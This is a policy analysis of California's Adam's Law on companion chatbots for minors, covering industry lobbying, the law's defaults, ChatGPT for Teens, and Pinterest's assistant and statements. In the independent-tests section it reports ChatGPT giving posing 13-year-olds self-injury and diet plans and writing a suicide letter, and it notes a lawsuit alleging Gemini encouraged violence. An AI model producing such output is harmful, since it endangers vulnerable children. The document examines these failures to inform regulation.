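OpenAI's part in the wider talks is better established. Ann O'Leary, its vice president for global policy, worked with the bill's three authors. A source told Forlini that the talks were at times "intense" but could not disclose the most contentious points. OpenAI said its role was to educate policymakers about how its models work. It also stressed that ChatGPT, unlike social media, has no endless feed, and that most teenagers use it for specific projects.

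OpenAI's letter of support to Newsom is dated 28 August, the same day as the amendments. In it, the company praised the bill's authors for seeking to preserve "responsible uses of memory" (OpenAI, 2026), so it probably knew what the final text would contain. It endorsed the bill publicly on 31 August, about two weeks after it launched ChatGPT for Teens.

O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, gave two main reasons for letting a chatbot use earlier conversations: it helps the chatbot recognise worrying patterns and apply safeguards consistently, and it lets a teenager continue a long learning project without starting again.

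The June version of the bill would have required companies to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to memory. The final version's definition of persistent conversational memory excludes information needed for the child's safety and for user preferences, including educational settings. Users aged 16 and 17 can also reopen stored conversations, provided the company does not use them to build lasting profiles. The law appears to allow full memory by default for them too, if the company has effective controls, for instance to stop the chatbot from returning to risky topics.

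These exceptions closely follow OpenAI's argument. OpenAI is on record as wanting memory and having talked to the authors, but TechNet had also objected to the June default, and no published document attributes the wording to either company or group. O'Leary may also have chosen her arguments to fit a text she had already seen.

The definition already exempts information needed to keep a child safe, so a company can watch for signs of danger across conversations without turning on memory for everything else. This weakens the safety argument for general memory and leaves convenience and learning as the main reasons for it. Those are real benefits, but a lonely 14-year-old may also find it harder to stop using a chatbot that remembers what they confided.

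For users under 16, memory stays off unless a parent with a linked account turns it on. OpenAI somewhat overstates this access in its letter, which presents the bill as preserving memory for everyone from 13 to 17. The company also expects further "opportunities to improve key provisions" while California implements the law, so it may ask for more changes.

OpenAI then endorsed four California AI bills together on 9 September, including SB 1119 and the auditor bill AB 1405. Nair (2026) saw the endorsements as part of a strategy to use state mandates to build a federal framework that favours incumbents. This is plausible for risk assessments, which cost small companies more relative to their size. It doesn't fit the audits well, because OpenAI will probably have to pay for them while most of its smaller rivals are exempt until 2032.

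### Anthropic and the adults-only exemption

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, does not allow users under 18. Forlini reported that this is why the company "was able to negotiate out of having to abide by the bill". She did not attribute the statement to Anthropic or to the authors, and it directly follows remarks by a spokesperson for OpenAI, a competitor.

The bill's text supports part of this account. Under the June version, a company that barred children would still have needed annual risk assessments and audits. The final version applies those duties only to operators that admit children after determining users' ages. The clause that limits them seems to have been added on 28 August, because in CalMatters' marked-up copy it refers only to section numbers that were new that day. It doesn't name Anthropic, and any company with an adults-only rule can use it.

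However, Anthropic's negotiations did not exempt it from the whole law. Under the text reproduced by GovBuddy, every adults-only operator still has age and publishing duties, which prosecutors can enforce. Those duties apply to Anthropic if Claude is a companion chatbot.

A child safety audit of a service with no children would have little to examine, which is a sensible argument for the exemption. But some children will get in, and an independent auditor could have tested how many. Under the final text, the public will have only the company's own description of its checks.

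### Google, Meta and Amazon

Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in the talks. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that those companies and Anthropic were "equally involved" and that each had its own "key points". OpenAI had an interest in saying this because it made the company look less like the bill's main corporate author. There is no public record of what Google, Meta and Amazon asked for in California, so no particular amendment can fairly be credited to them.

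Google's work in other states is better known. The NPR investigation that told the story of Cynthia Montoya's daughter, Juliana, was mainly about Google's role in drafting chatbot bills around the country. It found that technology companies were contributing heavily to state bills, and that some of the resulting laws exempt most of the popular chatbots. Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington considered bills this year largely modelled on SB 243, which consumer advocates regard as friendly to the industry.

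Google has reason to care about exemptions for general-purpose products because it faces a lawsuit over one, its Gemini chatbot. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in October 2025, alleges that Gemini encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google replied that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline.

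If Google sought a similar exemption for general assistants in California, it did not get one.

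## Redesigning chatbots for teenagers feature by feature

A company that lets teenagers use a companion chatbot has until 1 July 2027 to build the protected version that Adam's Law requires. Section 21812(d) governs what the chatbot may say to a child and how long the child may talk to it. Section 21813 limits advertising and the use of children's data. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, when the bill was public but not yet law. It already follows many of the law's rules on what a chatbot may say, but has no daily time limit and keeps memory on by default.

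### Settings that only a parent can change

The law sets four defaults for a child's account: no persistent conversational memory, no push notifications, a limit of one hour per session and a limit of two hours a day. Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these defaults, so families who never open the settings get the strictest version.

With memory off, a chatbot can't bring up on Thursday what a child told it on Monday. The rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. They can reopen old conversations, and they can have full memory by default if the company has effective controls, for instance on risky topics. The chatbot could then remember that a 17-year-old is revising for a chemistry exam, but it shouldn't bring up last week's conversation about skipping meals. The company decides which topics are risky, and the law doesn't define "effective".

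The permission to reopen old conversations starts at 16, so younger children presumably can't reopen them unless a parent turns memory on. The special permission for older teenagers would have little purpose if continuing an old conversation were different from using it in a new one, as a company could argue.

The hourly limit applies to a "single continuous usage session". The law doesn't define how long a break must last to end a session, so a company might let a child start again after a minute. The daily limit is harder to avoid, because it covers all the companion chatbots under one operator's control and includes time spent on homework. But it applies to each company separately, so a teenager could spend two hours on ChatGPT and another two on Gemini.

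Parents must be able to change each default, including by raising the time limits, and to switch off access for a child under 16. The law gives them no such right over 16- and 17-year-olds. Companies must also promote the controls through reminders and tutorials. They have a commercial reason to do this well, because a parent who links an account can lift the limits on the child's use.

### A 14-year-old with no linked parent account

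Suppose that in September 2027 a 14-year-old in California opens a chatbot at 4 p.m. to work on a history essay. The company knows her age, and no parent has linked an account to hers. She wants to chat for 90 minutes and come back in the evening.

The chatbot must stop at 5 p.m. If the company treats a ten-minute break as the end of a session, the teenager can start again at 5:10 and use her remaining 30 minutes. The chatbot must then stop until the next day, even if she hasn't finished her essay.

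That evening, the chatbot may keep her study settings, but it can't draw on the afternoon's discussion, so she may have to paste in her draft and explain the assignment again. If she had talked that afternoon about hurting herself, the chatbot could still take this into account, because the law's definition of memory leaves out information necessary for a child's safety.

The company can't send a teenager a notification at 7 p.m. to bring her back to the chatbot, and she can't change any of these settings herself. If her father links an account, he can turn on memory and give her more time.

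### Replies, notices and crises

The law lists 14 kinds of output that a company must take reasonable measures to prevent. Many concern the child's relationship with the chatbot, such as output that expresses or simulates romantic interest, claims the chatbot is conscious or capable of emotion, claims a special understanding of the child, or encourages the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The list also includes excessive flattery, discouraging breaks, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

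Most of the other outputs are more obvious dangers, such as encouraging self-harm, drinking or disordered eating, and producing obscene or sexual abuse material. The chatbot must not discourage a child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety worry, or help the child hide their chatbot use from parents.

The rules on emotional support will be the hardest to apply. If a lonely child tells a chatbot that nobody else understands her, the chatbot can answer kindly and suggest someone she could talk to, but it can't claim a special bond with her. A cautious company might make its chatbot deflect every mention of sadness, which would leave some children without a supportive answer when they're upset. The law only partly guards against this by expressly allowing age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances.

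Companies must also tell children, in language suited to their age, that they are talking to AI, and repeat the notice "periodically" during long conversations. The law sets no interval, but SB 243's three-hour interval would be useless here because sessions are capped at an hour by default.

The company needs a documented crisis protocol that refers a child to a hotline or similar service. If it determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, give the child a direct way to reach 988 (the national crisis line) or an equivalent, or do both. For the 14-year-old in the example, the company can only offer the crisis line. A company shouldn't notify a parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm.

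A company that notifies a parent must tell the child and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, during which it can't delete the child's account. A company that offers only the crisis line avoids these record-keeping duties unless it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. The law therefore makes the parental alert the more burdensome choice, although most parents would probably prefer it.

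Each duty applies only once the company itself determines that the danger is credible and imminent. A company that detects danger poorly would rarely have to act, though a prosecutor could argue that its whole protocol was inadequate.

### Advertising and data

A company may not show children advertising based on their activity across other businesses' sites and apps, or use personal information from their chats to target them. It may still show labelled, age-appropriate advertising based on the child's age, approximate location, device and any interest the child expresses in goods or services during the current session. A 15-year-old who asks about running shoes can see an advertisement for them. If she adds that she runs because she hates her body, the company can't use that to choose the advertisement, and it can't use her interest in shoes to build a profile of her.

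The company may not sell a child's personal information gathered through the chatbot. It may use or share the information only as necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, keep users and the service safe, comply with the law or defend legal claims. It also may not design its safety controls in ways that undermine users' choices, for instance by hiding the time limit behind a confusing series of screens.

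The law doesn't mention training AI models on children's conversations. A company could argue that training maintains the service, but it is hard to call using a particular child's conversations "necessary" when the chatbot would work just as well for her without them in the training data. Prosecutors are likely to raise this issue with companies that train on teenagers' chats.

### ChatGPT for Teens

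OpenAI automatically places users in ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its age prediction software estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The underlying chatbot is the same one adults use, but OpenAI has added safeguards on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence, along with break reminders and cues that the user is talking to AI. Much of the launch announcement is about schoolwork. Study Mode guides students through problems with questions, and a homework reminder is meant to detect when someone is looking for a shortcut.

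OpenAI's rules forbid the model from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence, or implying that ChatGPT has feelings or consciousness. Allison Mishkin, the company's head of child development, said it had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to "develop a relationship" with the model (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, Associated Press). A year earlier, Sam Altman had called emotional overreliance a "really common thing" among young people.

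Parental controls are optional, and both the parent and the teenager must agree to link their accounts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page for families, lists the default for each setting. The table compares these settings and OpenAI's other descriptions of the teen version with the law's duties, most of which begin in July 2027. "Met" means the feature would satisfy the law if it worked as OpenAI describes. "Not disclosed" means OpenAI's descriptions of the teen version give too little detail to judge.

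| Feature | Adam's Law | ChatGPT for Teens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, ages 13 to 15 | Off unless a parent turns it on | On by default where available | Not met |
| Memory, ages 16 and 17 | On by default only with effective controls | On by default; controls on risky topics not described | Not disclosed |
| Push notifications | Off by default | No default given | Not disclosed |
| Session limit | One hour | Break reminders | Not met |
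| Daily limit | Two hours | Optional quiet hours | Not met |
| Parental controls | Parent can change each default and block a child under 16 | Parent manages many settings, but the teenager can unlink | Partly met |
| Crisis response | Referral, plus a parental alert or direct crisis line access in an emergency | Alerts to linked parents after human review; direct crisis line access not described | Partly met |
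| AI notices | Repeated, in suitable language | Reminders and cues | Met |
| Romance, claims of feeling, encouraged reliance | Reasonable measures to prevent them | Forbidden by the model's rules | Met |
| Excessive flattery | Reasonable measures to prevent it | No specific measure described | Not disclosed |
| Diagnosis and treatment | Reasonable measures to prevent attempts | Health feature on by default; limits not described | Not disclosed |
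| Advertising | No targeting from personal information in chats | No ads on accounts identified as under 18 | Met |
| Use of data | Only for necessary purposes | Model training on by default, but a linked parent can turn it off | Partly met |

OpenAI falls short mainly on defaults that would reduce how much teenagers use ChatGPT or how much it remembers about them. Today the 14-year-old in the example could chat for the full 90 minutes, with reminders to take a break, then return in the evening for as long as she liked. OpenAI's July post *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues that reminders help build balanced habits while leaving teenagers free to use AI for learning and creativity.

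Reminders probably work best on people who were nearly ready to stop, and OpenAI's announcements don't include figures on how many teenagers stop after seeing one. A hard limit is more likely to make the heaviest users stop, but it will also interrupt a student who has a long project and no parent willing to link an account. OpenAI could add a hard limit without much trouble, since quiet hours already block access at set times.

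A limit on accounts might not be enough, however. An OpenAI help page on advertising refers to "logged-out experiences" of ChatGPT. Unless OpenAI applies the child protections there or closes that route, a teenager who reaches the two-hour limit could log out and carry on.

ChatGPT hardly gives parents the "ability to disable access" that Adam's Law requires, because a teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. The parent gets a notice but loses control over the settings. Under the law, an account without a linked parent would have to go back to the strict defaults, so a teenager couldn't gain extra hours by unlinking. But a 14-year-old whose mother had blocked access entirely might get two hours a day back.

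OpenAI doesn't let parents see what their teenagers discuss, apart from limited safety alerts, whereas Meta shows parents the recent topics. Adam's Law doesn't require either company to show parents topics or transcripts.

The Health feature is an odd default for a teen version of ChatGPT. It lets eligible American teenagers connect Apple Health data and medical records to the chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, which compares its adult and teen settings. Connecting records isn't diagnosis, but a teenager who has shared her sleep data and test results is quite likely to ask what is wrong with her. The law would then require reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from attempting a diagnosis.

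Adam's Law probably prompted little of this redesign. OpenAI published the behaviour rules for users under 18 in December 2025, and by July 2026 it had made break reminders more frequent and expanded its alerts to parents. The June text of the bill already included time limits and a rule that memory be off by default, but OpenAI launched the teen version in August without either. If the company adds them before July 2027, the law will be the most likely reason.

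### Independent tests

In 2025, before the teen version existed, researchers from a watchdog group tested ChatGPT by posing as vulnerable 13-year-olds. The chatbot typically warned them against risky behaviour, then gave them detailed, personalised plans for drug use, calorie-restricted diets or self-injury, according to Ortutay. It would also write a suicide letter to their parents if asked. A personalised plan for self-injury would be hard to defend under Adam's Law, even if a company argued that answering a request after a warning doesn't "encourage" self-harm.

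Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, some before the teen version launched and some after. On 7 October 2026, its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections failed, and some performed worse after the launch than before.

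The most worrying results were failures to alert parents. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) described the method on the institute's behalf. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on a new account linked to a parent's, told ChatGPT that she had cut herself before and wanted to cut deeper. She talked about self-harm for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. On another account, a tester wrote about making a plan to end her life and chatted for 30 minutes, also without triggering an alert. Even an hour of conversation about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder did not trigger one.

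The institute used more than a dozen new linked accounts and received no alerts during these explicit conversations. This small sample is enough to rule out an alert system that usually works. If each account had a 50% chance of producing an alert, the chance of getting none from 12 accounts would be about 1 in 4,000.

This calculation assumes that the accounts failed independently, but they were all new. OpenAI warns on its help page that alerts may not work until a few hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. If the testers started soon after linking, the delay could explain some or all of the missing alerts. The delay would still be a serious flaw, because a parent may well link an account on the day they become worried. OpenAI also says that the alerts are no substitute for real-time monitoring, and trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and eating disorders before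 it sends an alert.

Common Sense Media is an advocacy group with firm views on children and AI, but it had worked with OpenAI on a ballot measure nine months earlier. OpenAI also listed the group in its July post among the organisations it works with. These ties make the harsh rating more credible than it would be from a long-standing critic.

Some of the failures would not break Adam's Law even after July 2027. A company can respond to an imminent threat by connecting the child directly to a crisis line, and the law doesn't require alerts about eating disorders. It also doesn't cover homework, which Fowler reported the teen version did for children. NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) found that ChatGPT talked to teenagers like a friend. This is more relevant to the law because a friendly tone, though lawful on its own, can easily turn into encouraging a child to rely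 on the chatbot for emotional support.

Tom Siegel, who directs the institute, told NPR that teenagers should not use the product for now, and the institute asked OpenAI to keep them off ChatGPT until it is safe. OpenAI had already argued against shutting teenagers out in its July post, comparing it to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until they turned 18. It also reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. This shows that many teenagers find it useful, but the figure doesn't measure how many also confide in it, since the same teenager can ask about both algebra and self-harm.

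If OpenAI did what the institute asked, Adam's Law would exempt it from most of the duties in this section. But OpenAI would also lose users it has worked hard to keep, so it is unlikely to do this voluntarily.

### Memory as a safety aid

In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI called memory "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers. The argument has some force, because a chatbot that forgets each conversation can't distinguish a teenager who mentions skipping lunch once, and may have been busy, from one who mentions it ten times in a month and may have an eating disorder. O'Leary added that continuity can help ChatGPT avoid reinforcing harmful patterns.

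However, the law's exception for safety information already covers that use. The institute's tests also suggest that a lack of memory isn't the main problem. The testers talked explicitly about suicide and self-harm within single conversations, so ChatGPT had the relevant information, but no alert followed.

OpenAI could support its claim by running the same conversations over several days on test accounts with memory on and off, then publishing how often ChatGPT recognised the danger. It already reports under-18 evaluations in the safety documents for its models. The areas it named at the launch include self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content, but not emotional dependence, the risk memory seems most likely to increase.

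The case for memory as a learning aid is stronger, but a parent can turn memory back on for a long school project. This is a reasonable compromise for families who pay attention to the settings, but younger teenagers whose parents don't will lose any help memory would give them with learning.

OpenAI should find it easy to turn memory off for younger teenagers in California, because memory may already be off by default in some regions, according to its help page. Identifying which teenagers are under 16 will be harder. The age setting that users can check in ChatGPT has only two categories, under 18 and 18 or older, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If a teenager never gave a true date of birth, OpenAI may have to apply the stricter rule for under-16s or find a way to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

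## What Pinterest announced in September 2026

On 10 September 2026, the day Newsom signed Adam's Law, Pinterest endorsed the law and said it does not build AI companions. It also cited the adults-only rule it had applied to its chatbot for more than ten months. Pinterest has never let teenagers use the chatbot, so it has not had to redesign it for them.

### An assistant for adult shoppers

People use Pinterest to find images of things they might buy, make or do, and save those images to themed collections called boards. Pinterest Assistant, launched on 30 October 2025, lets them tap a microphone icon, say what they are looking for, and get a spoken reply with pictures.

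ChannelX's *New Pinterest Assistant AI feature for enhanced discovery and shopping* (2025), which closely follows Pinterest's launch release, gives the example of someone who wants throw pillows to match her living room. The assistant suggests pillows based on her boards and saved images, and on what people with similar tastes have saved. Pinterest designed it for shoppers who can't describe what they want but would recognize it. Matt Madrigal, the company's chief technology officer, said users can "ask about a vibe, style, colour or even show an image". The system also tracks how a user's preferences change over time, according to AI Magazine's *How Pinterest's Assistant brings Visual AI to Shopping*.

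Pinterest first released the assistant as a beta test for US users aged 18 and over, Engadget's *Pinterest has its own AI assistant now* reported on launch day. Pinterest planned to widen access in the following weeks and months and invited advertisers to try the assistant through their account representatives, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025).

The launch release gives no reason for the age limit. Restyle, another Pinterest AI tool, adds or removes furniture in a photo of a room, and its beta test is also for adults only, according to Releasebot's *Pinterest Updates & Release Notes*. Restyle carries no obvious risk of emotional dependence, so Pinterest may simply restrict new AI features to adults while it tests them. Adam's Law can't have prompted the assistant's age limit, because Padilla did not introduce the bill until February 2026.

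### The statement of 10 September

The marketing news site PPC Land covered the endorsement two days later in *Pinterest rules out companion AI as California enacts Adam's Law* (Rijo, 2026), reporting that Pinterest commended Newsom and praised the bill's three authors. Bill Ready, the chief executive, called the law "a smart step" and said companies need "clear guardrails and real accountability" as they build companion chatbots. He said some of these chatbots were appearing in "widely used social media platforms", but did not name the platforms. Meta is the obvious candidate, although it had suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters months earlier.

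Pinterest described companion chatbots as products built to simulate friendship, romance or emotional dependence, and said it does not cross that line. It said it does not build AI to mimic human relationships or design products to keep young people emotionally tethered to a machine, and called this a deliberate choice. It cited several existing restrictions as evidence:

- Only adults can use Pinterest Assistant, which is designed to redirect harmful or inappropriate conversations.
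- Accounts belonging to users under 16 are always private.
- Teenagers get limited social features.

Rijo noted that none of these settings was new and that Pinterest did not present them as new. The company announced no product change that day. The phrase "rules out" in his headline is slightly too strong, because Pinterest's reported claims are about what it builds now and include no explicit promise about what it will build later.

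The claims are also in slight tension with the company's own advertising. At the launch, Pinterest compared the assistant to "a best friend suggesting the perfect new look", and Ready said people would shop as they would with "that person who knows them best". Pinterest evidently wants the assistant to feel personal, which is also much of the appeal of a companion chatbot, although both remarks are about taste in clothes and furniture and don't make a search tool a simulated friend. Pinterest also describes companion chatbots by what they are built to do, which is not the law's test.

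Pinterest endorsed the bill too late to help it pass and was not among the supporters that the Assembly's committees listed in June and July.

### What Pinterest left open

Pinterest did not say how long its position would last. It could be sued for deceiving consumers if it built a simulated friend while still denying that it had. Such a lawsuit would be much harder to bring if Pinterest first announced a change of policy.

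Pinterest also did not name anyone outside the company who checks the commitment. Even if Adam's Law covered the assistant, it would not require such a check, because adults-only services do not need an audit. Pinterest says users under 18 must verify their age before they can change their birth date, but this does not catch a child who gave a false date when signing up.

Outsiders could test the assistant fairly cheaply. Over several days, adult testers could tell it they were lonely and record whether it steered them back to shopping or began to act as a confidant. They could also measure how often it redirected harmful conversations.

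Pinterest could later release an assistant for teenagers without contradicting the statement. An assistant that helped a 16-year-old find a dress for a school dance, and declined to discuss much else, would not simulate friendship or romance. This would end Pinterest's adults-only rule, but the company has not promised to keep that rule.

If the law covered such an assistant, Pinterest would lose the lighter treatment that adults-only services get. Pinterest is also too large for the temporary audit exemption. Digital Commerce 360 reported that the company took in $998 million in the second quarter of 2025 alone.

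Pinterest has a second conversational product, Ask Pinterest, an experimental app with limited access that it launched in June 2026. The app is for decisions that take several steps, such as planning a dinner party on a budget. It retains context across sessions, and Pinterest plans to use what it learns there in AI features for its main app, according to the trade publication Retail Dive (2026). That report gives no age limit for Ask Pinterest, and the limit Pinterest cited in September was for Pinterest Assistant, so it is unclear whether Ask Pinterest has one.

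### The survey Pinterest appears to have used

Pinterest cited a national study in the medical journal JAMA Network Open to show why the law matters. According to PPC Land, Pinterest claimed that about one in eight young Americans uses companion chatbots "and other generative AI tools" for help with mental health, and that about two-thirds of them do so at least monthly. Rijo found a footnote marker in the statement but no footnote, and identified *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) as a study that fits.

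The researchers surveyed people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025, using two panels recruited by randomly sampling American households. They contacted 2,125 people, of whom 1,058 responded. After weighting the answers to match the population, they found that 13.1% had sought advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. Of those, 65.5% did so at least monthly, and 92.7% found the advice somewhat or very helpful.

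The survey gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Snapchat's My AI as examples of generative AI and did not record which product anyone had used, so it did not measure the use of companion apps. Someone who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam would count the same as someone who confided nightly in a Character.AI character. Pinterest's claim is technically defensible because it includes the words "and other generative AI tools", but a reader could easily conclude that one in eight young people confide in AI companions.

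Pinterest's figure also includes adults. People aged 18 to 21 made up 37% of the weighted sample, and 22.2% of them had sought such advice. Since the overall rate was 13.1%, the rate among 12- to 17-year-olds must have been about 8%, or one in 13. More than 60% of those who had sought such advice were therefore old enough to use Pinterest Assistant. These numbers are rough because only 147 respondents were 18 or older.

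Pinterest could have used newer data. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a second survey by much of the same team, was published three months before Pinterest's statement. The table compares the two surveys. The rates for 12- to 17-year-olds and the shares of all respondents are calculated from the published percentages.

| | First survey | Second survey |
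|---|---|---|
| When | February and March 2025 | November 2025 |
| Respondents | 1,058 | 1,009 |
| Had sought mental health advice from AI | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Same, ages 18 to 21 | 22.2% | 24.1% |
| Same, ages 12 to 17 | About 8% | About 16% |
| Users who did so at least monthly | 65.5% | 42.8% |
| Monthly users as a share of all respondents | About 9% | About 8% |

The rate among minors seems to have roughly doubled, which would have supported Pinterest's point better than the figure it chose. But the share of young people who turn to AI at least monthly hardly changed, so most of the growth came from occasional users. Some of the growth may also come from changes in the questions. The second survey asked about chatbots by name, with Character.AI and Meta AI among its examples, and added feeling "stressed" to the list of moods. Like the first survey, it did not ask which chatbot people used.

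In the second survey, 63.3% of those who had sought advice had told nobody about it. That is a good argument for the law's crisis protocols, because parents can't step in if they don't know about the conversations.

Both surveys weaken Pinterest's reassurance about its own product. Most of the chatbots named in them were general assistants, which people can use for emotional support whatever the maker intended. Parents therefore learn less from knowing that Pinterest did not build its assistant to be a friend than from knowing that it keeps teenagers out.

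### Ready's earlier positions

Ready took up young people's mental health well before companion chatbots became a political issue. In 2023 he told advertisers to stop spending with Pinterest if it did not deliver the more positive service he had promised, according to The Media Leader's *Pinterest stakes its business on solving mental health crisis*. In January 2024, before technology executives testified to the Senate about children's safety, he compared social media to the tobacco industry in an op-ed, *Pinterest CEO: Big Tech must reject Big Tobacco's model* (Ready, 2024).

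Ready has also argued for years that phones should handle age checks. In September 2024, he called on Congress to make digital IDs the national standard and to require operating system makers to share age data with apps (*Pinterest CEO: To protect our kids online*, Ready, 2024). In December 2025, Pinterest endorsed the App Store Accountability Act, a federal bill by Senator Mike Lee of Utah that would require app stores to check ages and get a parent's consent before a child downloads an app. Ready wanted to make the app store "a one-stop shop for age verification" (Capitol Releases).

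Parents might well prefer a single age check to a separate one for every app, and an app that receives a reliable age doesn't have to collect identity documents. The arrangement also suits Pinterest, because the work falls mainly on Apple and Google. Biometric Update pointed out that Meta had welcomed the measure because it takes some of the responsibility off individual platforms.

Ready went further in March 2026, when he wrote in *Time* that social media should be banned for everyone under 16. "The time for self-regulation has passed," he wrote, according to PR Daily's *The Scoop*. He wanted real enforcement that held both phone operating systems and apps accountable. He noted that most of his fellow chief executives had dismissed Australia's ban. Without naming Evan Spiegel of Snap, he also criticised Spiegel's op-ed, which had called such bans "premature and performative".

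It is less clear how much such a ban would affect Pinterest. PR Daily noted that Ready anticipated the objection that his service has relatively few users under 16. Pinterest also calls itself a "visual search and discovery platform" and contrasts itself with social media, so it could argue that a ban didn't apply to it. Australia already has a ban, but a guide to Pinterest from eSafety, the Australian regulator, describes the accounts of 13- to 15-year-olds as always private, which suggests that children of that age can still have accounts.

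The week before it endorsed Adam's Law, Pinterest described its existing protections for teenagers in a promotional report, *The wellbeing edit* (2026). Strangers can't find teenagers through people search, only mutual followers can message them, and comments are off by default. These settings address harassment by other people and have little to do with chatbots, but they probably do more for the teenagers who use Pinterest today than a statement about a product those teenagers can't use.

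### The parental controls of November 2026

In November, Pinterest put its parental controls on a single page. *Pinterest simplifies parental controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) covered the change on the 23rd. Parents can adjust how much AI-generated content appears in a teenager's recommendations, how many notifications arrive and whether videos play automatically. The page also includes older controls over comments, mentions and personalised advertising, and links to the phone's screen-time and location settings.

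The AI control applies to images, not conversation. Users had complained that AI-generated pictures made it hard to find real things to buy or save. Pinterest began labelling such pictures in May 2025 and let users "dial down" the amount that October, as Engadget reported. Parents can now adjust the amount and lock the setting with a passcode. Once the passcode is on, a teenager needs permission to make any setting on the page less restrictive, according to Pinterest. As described, this is stricter than ChatGPT's parental controls, which a teenager can get around by unlinking the accounts.

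Ready said Pinterest had protections "built in, not bolted on". This is true of private accounts for under-16s, but the passcode protects only teenagers whose parents set it up. Pinterest did not design the controls to meet the rules on memory or time limits in Adam's Law, and they would not do so if the company opened its assistant to teenagers.

### Sincerity and commercial interest

The best evidence that Ready means what he says is that he was criticising social media's effect on young people more than two years before California passed its first companion chatbot law. He also seems to have accepted a financial cost for his position. *The decision that tanked Pinterest's stock helped make it a Gen Z winner* (Marioni, 2025), an article in Fortune, described him as having defied Wall Street to protect children. But as the headline suggests, the decision later helped Pinterest with young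 users, so it supports the commercial explanation too.

If that explanation is right, Pinterest is renouncing a business it never wanted. Ready told investors in Pinterest's *Q3 2025 Transcript* (2025) that the company had become an "AI-powered visual-first shopping assistant". Advertisers want people who are about to buy something, and someone who spends the evening confiding in a chatbot is not shopping. Pinterest therefore gives up very little by renouncing companions, and doing so sets it apart from Meta in the eyes of parents, regulators and advertisers.

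Pinterest treats teenagers' well-being as a selling point. *Pinterest promotes its role in teen well-being* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the September report as part of a push to encourage offline activity that had been central to Pinterest's promotion all year. *Pinterest teens re-pin 64% more, avoid posting selfies, data shows* (Rijo, 2026) suggests that the report's figures on teenagers' behaviour could change how brands reach young shoppers.

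Ready openly acknowledged this overlap in Fortune in January 2026, writing that oversight protects users and gives companies an incentive to compete on safe and positive experiences. If he is right, a company can both profit from a safer product and believe in it, and outsiders will rarely be able to tell the two motives apart.

Pinterest gives up almost nothing by not building companions. It probably gives up more by keeping teenagers away from its assistant. By Pinterest's own figures, they search 44% more than other users and save 64% more images, so they might use a conversational search tool heavily. Yet Pinterest presented the adults-only rule as a fact about the product and did not promise to keep it. If the rule is still in place in a few years, when the assistant is no longer new and rivals are courting young shoppers with theirs, that will be better evidence of sincerity than the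 September statement.

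## Whether the law applies to Pinterest's assistant

California's definition of a companion chatbot depends on what a system can do, not on what its maker intended, so a company can build one by accident. Pinterest says it does not build companion chatbots. Judging by the public evidence, Pinterest Assistant probably isn't one, mainly because nobody has shown that it will talk about anything other than finding things. That defence is weaker than Pinterest's statement suggests, and it could fail if a software update let the assistant discuss other subjects.

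Law firms that have written about the definition mostly agree that the maker's intention doesn't settle whether the law applies. ZwillGen, commenting on the same definition in SB 243, contrasted it with the European Union's AI Act, which applies according to a system's intended purpose. Bass, Berry & Sims took the same view of any chatbot outside the law's exclusions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes the definition as "focused on foreseeable use in emotionally oriented contexts". That reading favors Pinterest, because few people would foresee someone confiding in a tool that finds home furnishings. But the definition doesn't contain the word "foreseeable", so a court would have to read it in.

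### The definition applied to the assistant

Pinterest Assistant has a natural language interface, since people speak to it. The Verge's *Pinterest's new AI shopping assistant helps you pick a fit* reported at the launch that it accepted only voice, while AI Magazine also mentions text queries, but either would count as natural language.

To be covered by the law, a chatbot must also give "adaptive, human-like responses". The assistant's replies are adaptive, because they depend on what the user has saved. It is less clear whether they are human-like. The assistant answers mainly with pictures and narrates them briefly, which isn't much like a conversation. Pinterest says it runs mostly on a visual language model, not a typical text model, according to Social Media Today. But Pinterest advertised the assistant as "more than a typical chatbot" in the launch text that ChannelX published, so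 it would struggle to argue in court that the product is less than a chatbot.

Whether the assistant can meet social needs is the hardest part to judge. Social Media Today supposed that a user could in theory ask the assistant anything, and that it would look for matching images. A woman who tells it she is lonely might then see cosy living rooms and quotations about friendship, which an ordinary search engine could also show her. If the assistant also sympathises and asks about her day, it begins to look capable of meeting a social need. Pinterest says it designed the assistant to redirect harmful or inappropriate conversations, but a remark about loneliness isn't harmful or inappropriate, and the company hasn't said how the assistant responds to one.

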